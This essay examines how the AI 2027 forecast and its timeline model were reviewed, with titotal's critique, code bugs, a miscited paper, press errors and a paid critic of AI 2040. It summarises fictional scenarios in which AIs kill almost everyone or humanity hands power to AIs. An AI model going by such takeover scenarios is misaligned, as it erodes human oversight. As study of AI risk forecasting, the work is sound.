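# Should Forecasts Told as Stories Be Reviewed Before Publication? AI 2027 and the Norms of AI Risk Communication

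## Forecasts written as stories and the ways to check them

A narrative forecast is a story with dated events, offered as a guide to what may happen. The best-known one about artificial intelligence (AI) is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published online on 3 April 2025. The story starts in the middle of that year with AI assistants that bungle everyday tasks. By early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has AI that can do nearly all of its programming. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the race between the United States and China goes on and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and its AI turns out to share human goals. The story comes with several research supplements,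 including a computer model of when the main milestones will arrive.

In June 2025, after a video about the story had drawn millions of views, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the computer model. People then argued about what should have happened before release. The economist Tyler Cowen said that talk of AI catastrophe needs "traditional peer review and formal modeling", and that the critique had shown why. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the critique was the peer review, because the authors had posted their best attempt, a capable stranger had found faults in it, and the authors were now correcting them.

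Should outside experts check work like this before wide release, and should they have the power to delay or change it? The answer depends largely on what the authors are claiming, which is surprisingly hard to determine when the forecast is a story with dates.

### What kind of claim a story makes

A forecast is an estimate of what will actually happen, and climate scientists have had to use the word strictly. The CPUC's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, a glossary from California's utilities regulator, repeats the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A climate forecast is an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, usually in probabilities. A climate projection is the simulated response to an assumed path of future emissions, so it depends on that assumption.

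The IPCC (2007) defined a scenario in its Fourth Assessment Report as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. People who write about AI use the word more loosely, to mean a description of one possible future to which the author may or may not add a claim about how likely it is.

The following three sentences are an invented example. In March 2031 a large container port lets an AI system run its cranes. In June the dockers strike. In September the government orders the port to switch the system off.

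If the author means this as a forecast, she thinks these events are the most likely course, and by October 2031 anyone will be able to check whether she was right. If she means it as a scenario, she may think a strike is improbable and still want the port's managers to ask whether anyone on site could work a crane by hand. An uneventful June would not count against her. If she means it as a narrative forecast, she broadly expects ports to automate at about that time, a backlash to follow, and a government to step in, but she gives exact months only because a story needs them. The words are the same in all three cases, so readers can't tell which she intends unless she says so.

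In the foreword to AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their "best guess" and give "predictive accuracy" as their goal, while granting that it depicts one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo, the lead author, told the journalist Jasmine Sun in an interview, *forecasts vs. fiction*, that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, whereas his team was trying to guess what would happen.

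*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, instead describes AI 2027 as a "scenario exercise". It advises officials to prepare for what AI forecasts describe without first settling the odds, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. That is a sensible use of the story, but a less ambitious one than its authors intended. A reviewer who reads AI 2027 as a forecast will check whether its probabilities are right, as well as whether it is coherent and useful as a scenario. The authors invited that stricter review, so it seems fair to apply it.

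### Why a detailed story is improbable

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. Every step on its own looks like a reasonable bet. The probability of the whole story is the product of the ten:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

With twenty such steps, the probability falls to about 1%. For a ten-step story to have a 50% chance of coming true, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

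Kokotajlo accepts this. He told Sun that each added claim makes the story less likely, and that the chance of literally this scenario is extremely small. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with Filan (2026), Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop. The team had forced itself to name specific goals, knowing that any specific answer would probably be wrong.

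Critics can misuse this calculation, however. The 80% must be the probability of each step given the steps before it. Events in a story are often connected. If AI automates programming early, for example, several later steps become more likely, and a critic who multiplies their stand-alone probabilities will usually get a figure that is too low. The 11% is also the probability of only one route to the outcome. In the port example, the government might ban the system after an accident instead of a strike, so a ban for any reason is more likely than the ban in the story. A low probability for the whole story therefore does not refute the general claim, although a series of believable steps is not enough to establish it either.

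Authors who try to improve their odds by choosing the likeliest event at every point will end up with a story calmer than the world will probably be, as Lifland explained to Filan. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. An author who always picks the likelier option will never include such a shock, but the chance of at least one over three years is about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more shocks, even though critics could easily have attacked each one. By this reasoning, a reviewer who removed every unlikely event would make the forecast worse.

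### The most likely year and the middle year

Dates bring a separate difficulty because the modal year, the single most likely year for an event, can differ from the median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ by four years in the following invented forecast, made in 2025.

| Year | Chance that the event happens in this year | Chance that it has happened by the end of this year |
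|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 9% | 41% |
| 2030 | 7% | 48% |
| 2031 | 5% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47%, spread thinly over many years | |

The modal year is 2027 and the median year is 2031. The median is later because the event cannot happen before the forecast begins but may happen decades after it, which gives the distribution a long tail of later years. Naming 2027 as the modal year commits the forecaster to little, since she thinks there is an 85% chance that the event will not happen that year. One newspaper could report that she predicts 2027 and another that she predicts 2031, and both would have some justification.

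The year in the title of AI 2027 was a modal year. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been "annoying". Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile" fast scenario, meaning there is a one-in-five chance that things go at least that quickly. In the table above, 2027 has exactly that position. The team added a plain note about modes and medians to the foreword in November 2025.

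The confusion affected press coverage. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the story, complained that newspapers including the Guardian had compared its old modal year with newer figures of another kind, which made the forecast appear to slip further than it had. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. A reader who counts from 2027 will overestimate both delays. The organisation conceded that it had not shown its old medians very prominently.

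### Who reviews, what they see and whether they can stop release

People who call for "review" do not always mean the same arrangement. Pre-publication review is any outside check before wide release.

| Kind of check | Who picks the reviewers | What they see | Can they stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicited feedback | The authors | Whatever draft the authors send, sometimes only a part | No. The authors are free to ignore the comments |
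| Peer review | An independent editor | The full manuscript, often with data and code | The editor can demand changes or refuse publication, but only in that journal |
| Evaluation council | The authority that sets up the council | The prediction and the evidence for it | Not as a rule. The council advises officials on whether to take the prediction seriously |
| Commissioned critique | The authors | The finished or nearly finished work | No. The criticism appears alongside the work |
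| Post-publication review | Nobody. Critics choose themselves | Whatever the authors have made public | No. The work is already out |

AI 2027 solicited feedback and received comments from more than 100 people. Asking more people does not fix the method's main weakness, which is that the authors choose whom to ask and what to do with the answers. The public usually cannot tell which objections the authors rejected.

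Peer review takes both decisions away from the authors, but dynomight (2025) points out in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse* that if one editor rejects a paper, scientists can send it to another journal. Reviewers also tend to come from the authors' own community and share its habits of thought. Anyone with a website can publish without a journal, and most people in this field do. Sarma and colleagues found the literature on AGI forecasting mainly in blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms. Kokotajlo's team therefore did not skip a customary step.

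Governments have set up councils to evaluate earthquake predictions. Such a council can give competent advice to a mayor who hears an alarming prediction, without silencing anyone. A commissioned critique helps readers more directly because they see the objection alongside the claim, but it works only if the authors choose a critic who really disagrees with them.

When review happens after publication, what gets checked depends on how much attention it attracts. Titotal says, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that the original plan was to dismiss AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, and that only its continued spread prompted a closer look. Mowshowitz approved of this order, saying that authors who want review should first attract views. But by then viewers have seen the uncorrected version, which is a problem for anyone worried about its effect on them. Little-known work also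 goes unreviewed. A commenter on dynomight's essay observed that in machine learning research, careful public criticism goes overwhelmingly to famous papers, while peer review forces some expert to read the obscure ones. Authors also cannot easily get criticism by asking for it. Kokotajlo's team held a contest for rival scenarios and received about 15 entries, most of which he judged poor.

### What there is to check

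Reviewers of a narrative forecast may examine its model, its cited facts, its framing, or the plausibility of its story. Skill at checking one of these does not help much with checking the others.

The model is the part most like ordinary science. A reviewer needs the code and enough mathematics to check whether the curves fit past data, whether the model allows for uncertainty in its most important inputs, and whether it gives absurd results when the starting values change. Titotal did this for AI 2027, but such checks seem to be rare elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each built an influential model that predicts AI progress from growth in computing power, and Sarma and colleagues report that neither model has had systematic independent replication or hostile testing.

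A story may be only loosely connected to the model published with it. Lifland told Filan that the team finished its timeline forecast late, when moving the plot by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, and that the forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. A mistake in the model therefore might not affect the plot, and a reviewer who approved the model would not have approved the plot as well.

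Readers can check the facts a story cites without taking a view about the future. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *ai 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, objects to how AI 2027 uses one technical paper. According to the post, the researchers had tested their method only on narrow mathematical tasks and said they had no proof it would work on more subjective ones, but AI 2027 relies on it for more than narrow mathematical tasks. Anyone can settle this complaint by reading the paper.

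Plausibility is much harder to settle. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, went through the plot and judged each passage less likely than the one before, with a less believable cause. He doubted, for instance, that any company would have AI that was "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. Such a judgement is itself a forecast, so a reviewer who held the story back because of it would have been favouring one person's guess about late 2025 over another's, and would have needed a track record as much as the authors did.

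Framing covers the title, the graphics and the publicity. Lifland told Filan that the name AI 2027 had helped focus readers on the date more than the team expected, and that some people were annoyed to learn that the year was not the authors' median. The critics Sun summarises also object largely to the presentation, because they think the format and the authors' credentials make catastrophe look inevitable. The AI Futures Project's forecasting website opened by default with Lifland's estimates, labelled with his name, but reporters attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo until the organisation changed the default. A journal's reviewers would probably have caught none of these problems, because they read a manuscript, and the website, charts and video usually come later. Many members of the public see those first and never open the supplements.

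## AI 2027: its review before release and the errors found afterwards

The AI 2027 website puts the story in a main column, with a panel of numerical forecasts beside it and expandable boxes that give the reasoning behind particular claims. Five supplements cover computing power, the arrival of automated coding, the speed of progress after that, the goals AIs might develop, and security. The team also released the roughly 300 lines of code for its timeline model.

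Few readers could check the code, so the authors' reputations mattered. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a shorter story of the same kind, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that it got many things wrong, but he did foresee both sweeping export controls on AI chips and AI that reasons step by step in writing. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, wrote the forecasts of computing power and security.

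The team wrote the race ending first and thought it was the more likely one. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful route from roughly the same starting point, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. In the podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told Filan that they had tried to write a good ending in which making AI share human goals takes longer than two or three months. They could not find geopolitical assumptions that made such an ending realistic, so the published version relies on humanity getting lucky.

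### War games and a hundred commenters

Lifland wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before release. The team worked forward one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. When it got to the strangest parts of 2027, it stopped to run war games, about 25 over the whole project. In one, the players asked their advanced AIs to build a reliable lie detector. Governments could then verify compliance with a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day, and the American president used the device for loyalty tests, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun in the jasmi.news interview that his team had not been thinking about lie detectors until that game.

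That is a real benefit, which a referee reading a manuscript would probably not have provided. However, the organisers choose the starting situation, so a game can help players explore what might follow if AI research is automated early, but it gives almost no evidence about whether that will happen.

The team also sought a broader check by soliciting comments in several rounds, the largest at the end of December 2024. The commenters included dozens of specialists in AI governance, dozens in technical work, people from Washington think tanks, and some congressional staff. They had little to offer on some points. For example, when Kokotajlo asked them who would win the 2028 presidential election, nobody knew, and the team wrote in JD Vance as a guess.

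The number of commenters is also weak evidence of how closely each of them read the draft. Marcus, who later criticised the plot, said he read a small piece of it, and the authors replied that they had sent him the whole website.

Timing also limited what the December commenters could check. The model that critics later faulted extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR published its measurements on 19 March 2025, fifteen days before AI 2027 came out, so the commenters can hardly have checked a model fitted to those measurements. They had not seen the final prose either. From January to March, the team worked through the comments and built the website while Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo says the events remained the team's best guess despite the changes in style. The team worked until the deadline and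 published one of the site's main graphs in a simplified form because Lifland ran out of time to replace it.

The team expected mistakes and advertised payments to people who found them, so much of the checking was always going to happen in public, after release.

### Readers, viewers and officials

Within a few weeks the team counted almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The YouTube video has millions of views and probably reached more people than the website. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

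The story's influence on officials is harder to measure. Some congressional staff commented on the draft, and the AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The invitation to testify shows that senators wanted to hear from him, but not how many had read the story.

The authors later said in their defence that AI 2027 went viral and the timeline model did not. That is probably true, but people can find a story more credible because it comes with research, even if they never open the research. Titotal suspected that this combination of story and research was why people treated AI 2027 as a serious project.

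### A curve that reaches infinity

The model estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a person. It relies on a measure METR calls the time horizon. METR gives AIs software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. The best public model in early 2025 had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes.

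The forecasters then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with Lifland, chose a month and a half, while Lifland chose ten years. They also had to decide how the horizon would grow. Lifland gave 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, 45% to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to slower growth.

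Titotal's main target was the curve with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. Written as a formula, the horizon after *t* months is

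15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.6).

After month 45 the bracket is negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional power has no ordinary value. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. This shows how strong an assumption the curve is, though it does not by itself discredit the curve, because the model stops using it once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. The following table gives the waiting times calculated from the central values, ignoring any help that AI gives to research and assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

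| Horizon needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's. The difference delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last.

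The starting horizon matters just as little. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which no working AI could have, and ran the simulation again. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because about half the runs did not use the shrinking doublings. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), Lifland and his colleagues replied that the starting horizon should not be changed alone. They argued that doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, so a much weaker AI would also have a much longer first doubling, and the whole curve would shift to later dates. This seems to me a good answer to the nanosecond example, although the published code did not link the length of the first doubling to the starting horizon.

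Another problem remains even if the starting and finishing points barely matter, because the date then depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and on the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks. The model let the first doubling time vary, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months, but held the 10% fixed in every run. At 5%, the horizon would have become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30. The authors had also fixed the initial horizon at exactly 15 minutes, which they still think makes little difference. Lifland let the shrinkage vary in a revised model that he posted by early June 2025, when titotal had already written most of the critique.

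### Whether the doublings should shrink at all

The authors' main argument starts by supposing that an AI will eventually be better than people at every coding task, however long, which would make its time horizon infinite. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite point, which no exponential curve does. METR's own researchers had made the same argument. Lifland adds the intuition that someone who can plan and correct mistakes over a hundred-year project needs few new abilities for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require a lot of new knowledge.

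If all of this is right, growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but the change need not begin at 15 minutes, and the shrinkage per doubling need not be 10%. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial somewhere between weeks and months. He later wrote down how much harder some doublings seemed than others, without first working out what his answers implied. They implied a shrinkage of about 7% per doubling at the short end and 30% at the long end, though he does not regard this as strong evidence. He nevertheless told Filan that in the newer model he puts about 90% on faster-than-exponential growth, so on this point the critique moved him in the opposite direction from what titotal wanted.

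METR's 11 data points could not settle when a superhuman coder would arrive. Titotal drew six curves that could each be defended as fitting them, given plausible reasons for ignoring some points. Depending on the curve and the time horizon required, a superhuman coder would arrive in about a year, in ten years, or never. The AI 2027 team replied that they liked this passage and would happily have published it. They and Titotal mainly disagree about what to do next. Titotal would rather make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty than predict dates. Lifland argues that people cannot avoid assuming a date. For example, someone deciding whether to start law school is betting on when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work, even if she refuses to think about it.

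AI 2027's supplement argued that progress was accelerating partly because companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to. Titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress, because if older models waited longer before release, the gaps between generations were larger than the release dates suggest. The argument was later removed.

### A bug that a backward run would have caught

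The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and, in Lifland's central estimate, 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. The code filled in the values between by taking geometric means, so halfway along the factor was

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Titotal ran the calculation backwards to see what it implied about the past. The speed-up factor soon fell below 1, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed research down. The calculation also implied that research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was between 3% and 30%.

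Lifland had intended something else. He meant to average the part of the factor above 1 and then add the 1 back, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

at the halfway point and can never fall below 1. Correcting the mistake moves the median arrival of a superhuman coder nine months later. It also improves the fit between the shrinking-doublings curve and METR's past measurements, while the exponential curve fits worse than before. In *Response to titotal’s critique* the authors call the improved fit largely luck, since they had never run the model backwards before release. They think such tests deserve limited weight, because METR's series is short, noisy and stitched together from three benchmarks. That is a fair reason not to choose a curve by its fit alone. But they also grant that the test would have exposed the bug.

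Titotal found a different kind of fault in the more elaborate method, which the authors preferred. That method started from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which implied that AIs would match the best humans between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand, and Lifland's ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors replied that they had described these adjustments in the text, but accepted that readers could miss them. They rewrote the passage and dropped RE-Bench from their next model, saying they had kept it until then partly because they were short of time.

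The criticism also contained an error. Titotal at first claimed that the supplement left out the hand-entered dates altogether, but they were in a table, and titotal apologised and corrected the post.

### The graph that people shared

AI 2027 includes a graph that fits a rising curve to past time horizons. When METR measured new models, Alexander wrote that the results fell on the curve the team had predicted, and Kokotajlo posted that they seemed consistent with it, though it was far too early to say. But Lifland had drawn that curve himself rather than generating it from the timeline model. His curve was simpler. It assumed each doubling would get 15% easier instead of 10%, and he tuned it to roughly match the story's timing. The first version of the graph also showed one model's horizon as 30 minutes when the measured value was 15, and left out the two oldest models, which fitted the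 curve badly.

Well after titotal's critique, the authors discovered that even the simpler curve was wrong. A coding error had made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon, rather than of the time horizon itself, 15% easier. The resulting curve lay at the edge of what the actual model produced and rose faster in 2025 than the model's central path.

The authors apologised, published a corrected graph, and added that they had, if anything, understated their case, because the same measurements would have looked better against the real model's lower path. Later data support this. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that coding horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path but only 0.66 times the pace of the original public graph. The mistake therefore made the forecast look less accurate, and for months people judged AI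 2027 by a graph that did not match its model.

### What the corrections changed

The team paid $500 each to titotal and to Peter Johnson, who had raised problems earlier but never wrote a long public post about them. Lifland and Kokotajlo first commented that the faults were not enough to move their overall median significantly, then amended the comment to say that the faults might be enough. With all the repairs, including a few small ones the authors added, the median for the simpler method under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

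The authors describe this as normal for a young field and cite another well-known model whose median moved by about ten years when someone fixed an error in it. They also stress that 30% is still a large chance, and I think they are right that the corrected model leaves 2027 a serious possibility. But the error was large enough to be worth catching early, because a reader in April 2025 who looked only at this method would have thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 more likely than not, and the corrected version made it less likely than not.

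Titotal accepted rough models as an exercise, but objected to presenting one as rigorous research, attaching it to a story and promoting it on podcasts when some people were making life decisions based on it. The AI 2027 team replies that it never claimed the certainty of physics, and the front page does call the scenario a best guess, but the supplement had no comparable warning. Lifland wrote soon after the critique that he hesitated to add one because outsiders might then dismiss the forecast as useless, and he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The team has since added a statement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

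### A paper that does not support its sentence

The accusation in the Effective Altruism Forum post that AI 2027 misrepresents scientific papers does not concern the model. The paper at issue, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describes a training method that splits a hard problem into easier ones and has the AI learn from the combined answers.

AI 2027 links to the paper in a sentence about early, minor successes in self-improvement "for general intelligence". The paper's experiments covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The method calls for a person to split up the problems, but in the experiments a hand-written program did this. The critic is right about this sentence, because the paper reports no success with general intelligence.

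A few lines later, however, AI 2027 acknowledges this limit. It says early versions of the method work on mathematics and coding problems with clear answers. It then predicts that by 2027 AIs will be good enough at judging more subjective work to extend the method, which no earlier paper could have documented. The authors should still give readers a reason to expect this change, and the citation does not provide one.

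The critic also alleges in the post that such misuse runs throughout AI 2027, but leaves the other examples, including two more papers cited in the same passage, for a later review. So far the critic has demonstrated one overstated citation, which is far from enough to show a pattern.

### The year in the title

The year in the title also caused trouble, which correcting the code could not fix. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI risk, said he had shaken his head at the title. He thought it would bring the team attention in the short term but damage their credibility when 2027 came, and that more cooperative people would share the damage. He had not complained at the time because he did not expect it to make a difference. Kokotajlo replied that it probably would have. His team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, before choosing a name, and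 Kokotajlo had at one point argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

A different title might not have removed the year. Kokotajlo recalled that he originally favoured "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 story, and that colleagues persuaded him the name should be short and contain the number. Even the proposed web address for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" had 2027 in it. Although the name drew a lot of attention to one year, Lifland thinks it did some good, because many people came away believing that powerful AI could arrive soon.

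The authors had disclosed their later medians from the start, but only in a footnote until November 2025, when they added the note in the foreword. Two months later, newspapers and magazines still misreported the forecast. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Inc ran a headline about an expert predicting that AI would end humanity that year, although in the story the killing comes in 2030. The Independent and the Washington Post muddled the comparison of old and new dates in the same way as the Guardian. A note on a website evidently does little to inform journalists who work from the title or from each other's articles.

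### How the forecast has fared

A faulty model can still give the right date. If a superhuman coder arrives in August 2027, the date will match the median that the buggy code produced. If none arrives until 2035, that will not show that titotal's objections to the curve were correct, because even the uncorrected model gave later dates a substantial chance. As of December 2026, the year in the title has not begun, so the available evidence covers only the period leading up to it.

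On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they estimated how fast the world was moving relative to the story. The overall result was roughly 65%, meaning that a change that takes 12 months in the story would take about 18. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

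The scores for individual predictions vary widely. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AIs can fix real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The overall score also depends on the averaging method. When the authors averaged individual predictions instead of categories, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84% from the February data, and they explained why they trusted those figures less. The authors had an obvious interest in the result because they were grading their own work, but they chose the less flattering average and published the spreadsheet so others can check the calculations.

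Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and then came back. The table shows each man's median for AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Position at publication |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the story; for Lifland, early results from a new model |
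| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | About 18 months earlier | Faster progress in coding |

Only part of the move in 2025 therefore came from correcting mistakes, and the return to earlier dates in 2026 came mostly from new evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 after new measurements from METR. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement of the kind titotal had criticised, and it brought his date forward. His median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

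In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they were surprised when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. The team's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even under Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive in the team.

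By their calculation, the speed-up was five months ahead of AI 2027, even though the July grading put the story's predictions as a whole behind schedule. Both can be true because the grading averages many things, including benchmark scores and company valuations, while the November comparison covers only how much AI is accelerating AI research. The rest of the plot depends most on that acceleration, which is also hard to measure, as the width of METR's range suggests.

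The update appeared on 10 November 2026. All its authors now thought that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately and substantially slowed. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of an AI that could replace researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The existing model gave February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched the new speed-up. The authors could not confidently explain why the unrestricted model had failed.

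They opened the post by explaining that they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions, and they asked readers for corrections. In the same post they called for the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development.

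## AI scenarios and reports with more formal review

Four months before that hurried update, in July 2026, the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which had taken it about a year. It is a story in which the American and Chinese governments agree to hold AI development back. Their intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, after which humanity hands control of the world to AIs.

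### A paid critic at the launch

During that year the team employed a part-time consultant, mostly to criticise drafts and suggest improvements. The team acted on some of the suggestions, then asked the consultant to write up the remaining objections for publication on launch day. It did not review the critique before it appeared. The consultant disclosed the payment and warned readers not to treat the critique as fully unbiased.

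The main objection was that AI 2040, as an optimistic forecast, mixes prediction with recommendation. This format can show how the parts of a good future might fit together, but readers cannot tell whether the authors want a given event in the story, have no view on it, or dislike it and included it for realism.

In the story, alignment (the work of making AIs share human goals) becomes a science in 2038, and people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand power to them in 2040. The consultant wanted a far slower handover, because most people could not understand and consent to such a change so quickly. The writers may want that too but think it politically impossible, or they may think 2040 is late enough. A critic who attacks the date therefore doesn't know whether she disagrees with them about what is good or about what is achievable.

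The same doubt applies to the pace of change after the deal, which the story describes as "five centuries in five years". The consultant doubted that anyone wants this, even people who favour rapid AI development, and worried that if safety advocates proposed a plan this fast, slower plans would look unreasonable. The consultant had advised the team to remove every date after the deal, because progress from then on should depend on things nobody can predict, such as how citizens vote, but the team put one of those dates in the title.

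The authors partly answered the objection in their launch post, where they called the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and explained that 2040 is the year to which the two governments delay superintelligence. Kokotajlo also replied directly to the critique, writing that he was sympathetic to the criticisms, as the consultant knew from their private conversations. His reply concedes a good deal, but readers still can't tell from the word "recommendation" which details the authors would change if they could. Another reader suggested that the appendices and a collapsed section might already deal with this. If they do, the explanation is about as visible as the median dates in AI 2027 were when they were in a footnote.

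Even with the label, the plan still involves a forecast, because the authors think it is plausible enough to aim for. One commenter asked them to estimate its probability, expecting the figure to be too low to bother with. A plan with poor odds can still be worth promoting if the alternatives are bad enough, but nobody can judge that without at least a rough estimate.

Kokotajlo did object strongly to a separate criticism, that the team had accepted the idea of a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities too uncritically. The consultant argued that measured capabilities have risen much faster than AI's effects on the world. Someone who saw today's test scores ten or twenty years ago would probably have expected a transformed society, so anyone who predicts near-vertical growth should explain why the next decade will not bring the same gap. Kokotajlo answered that he had made more public predictions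 than almost anyone, and that he had overestimated some effects (AI-powered persuasion) and underestimated others (the revenue of AI companies). He also argued that AI speeding up research inside the companies is itself a real effect, probably the most important one. METR's November estimate of that speed-up supports this last point but does not settle the consultant's question of how quickly the effects will spread beyond the companies.

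Paying a consultant gave the team a critic who had time to read a very long document and who, having followed the drafts, knew which objections had survived revision. The fee also gave the consultant a reason to be gentle, but the critique still advised readers to largely ignore the scenario's timeline. The team's choice of critic probably limited the criticism more than the fee did. The consultant expected control over AI to matter about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military does now, and someone with Marcus's doubts about current AI would have started from different assumptions. Readers also learned only about the objections the team had not met, because the team had already revised the text to address the ones it accepted.

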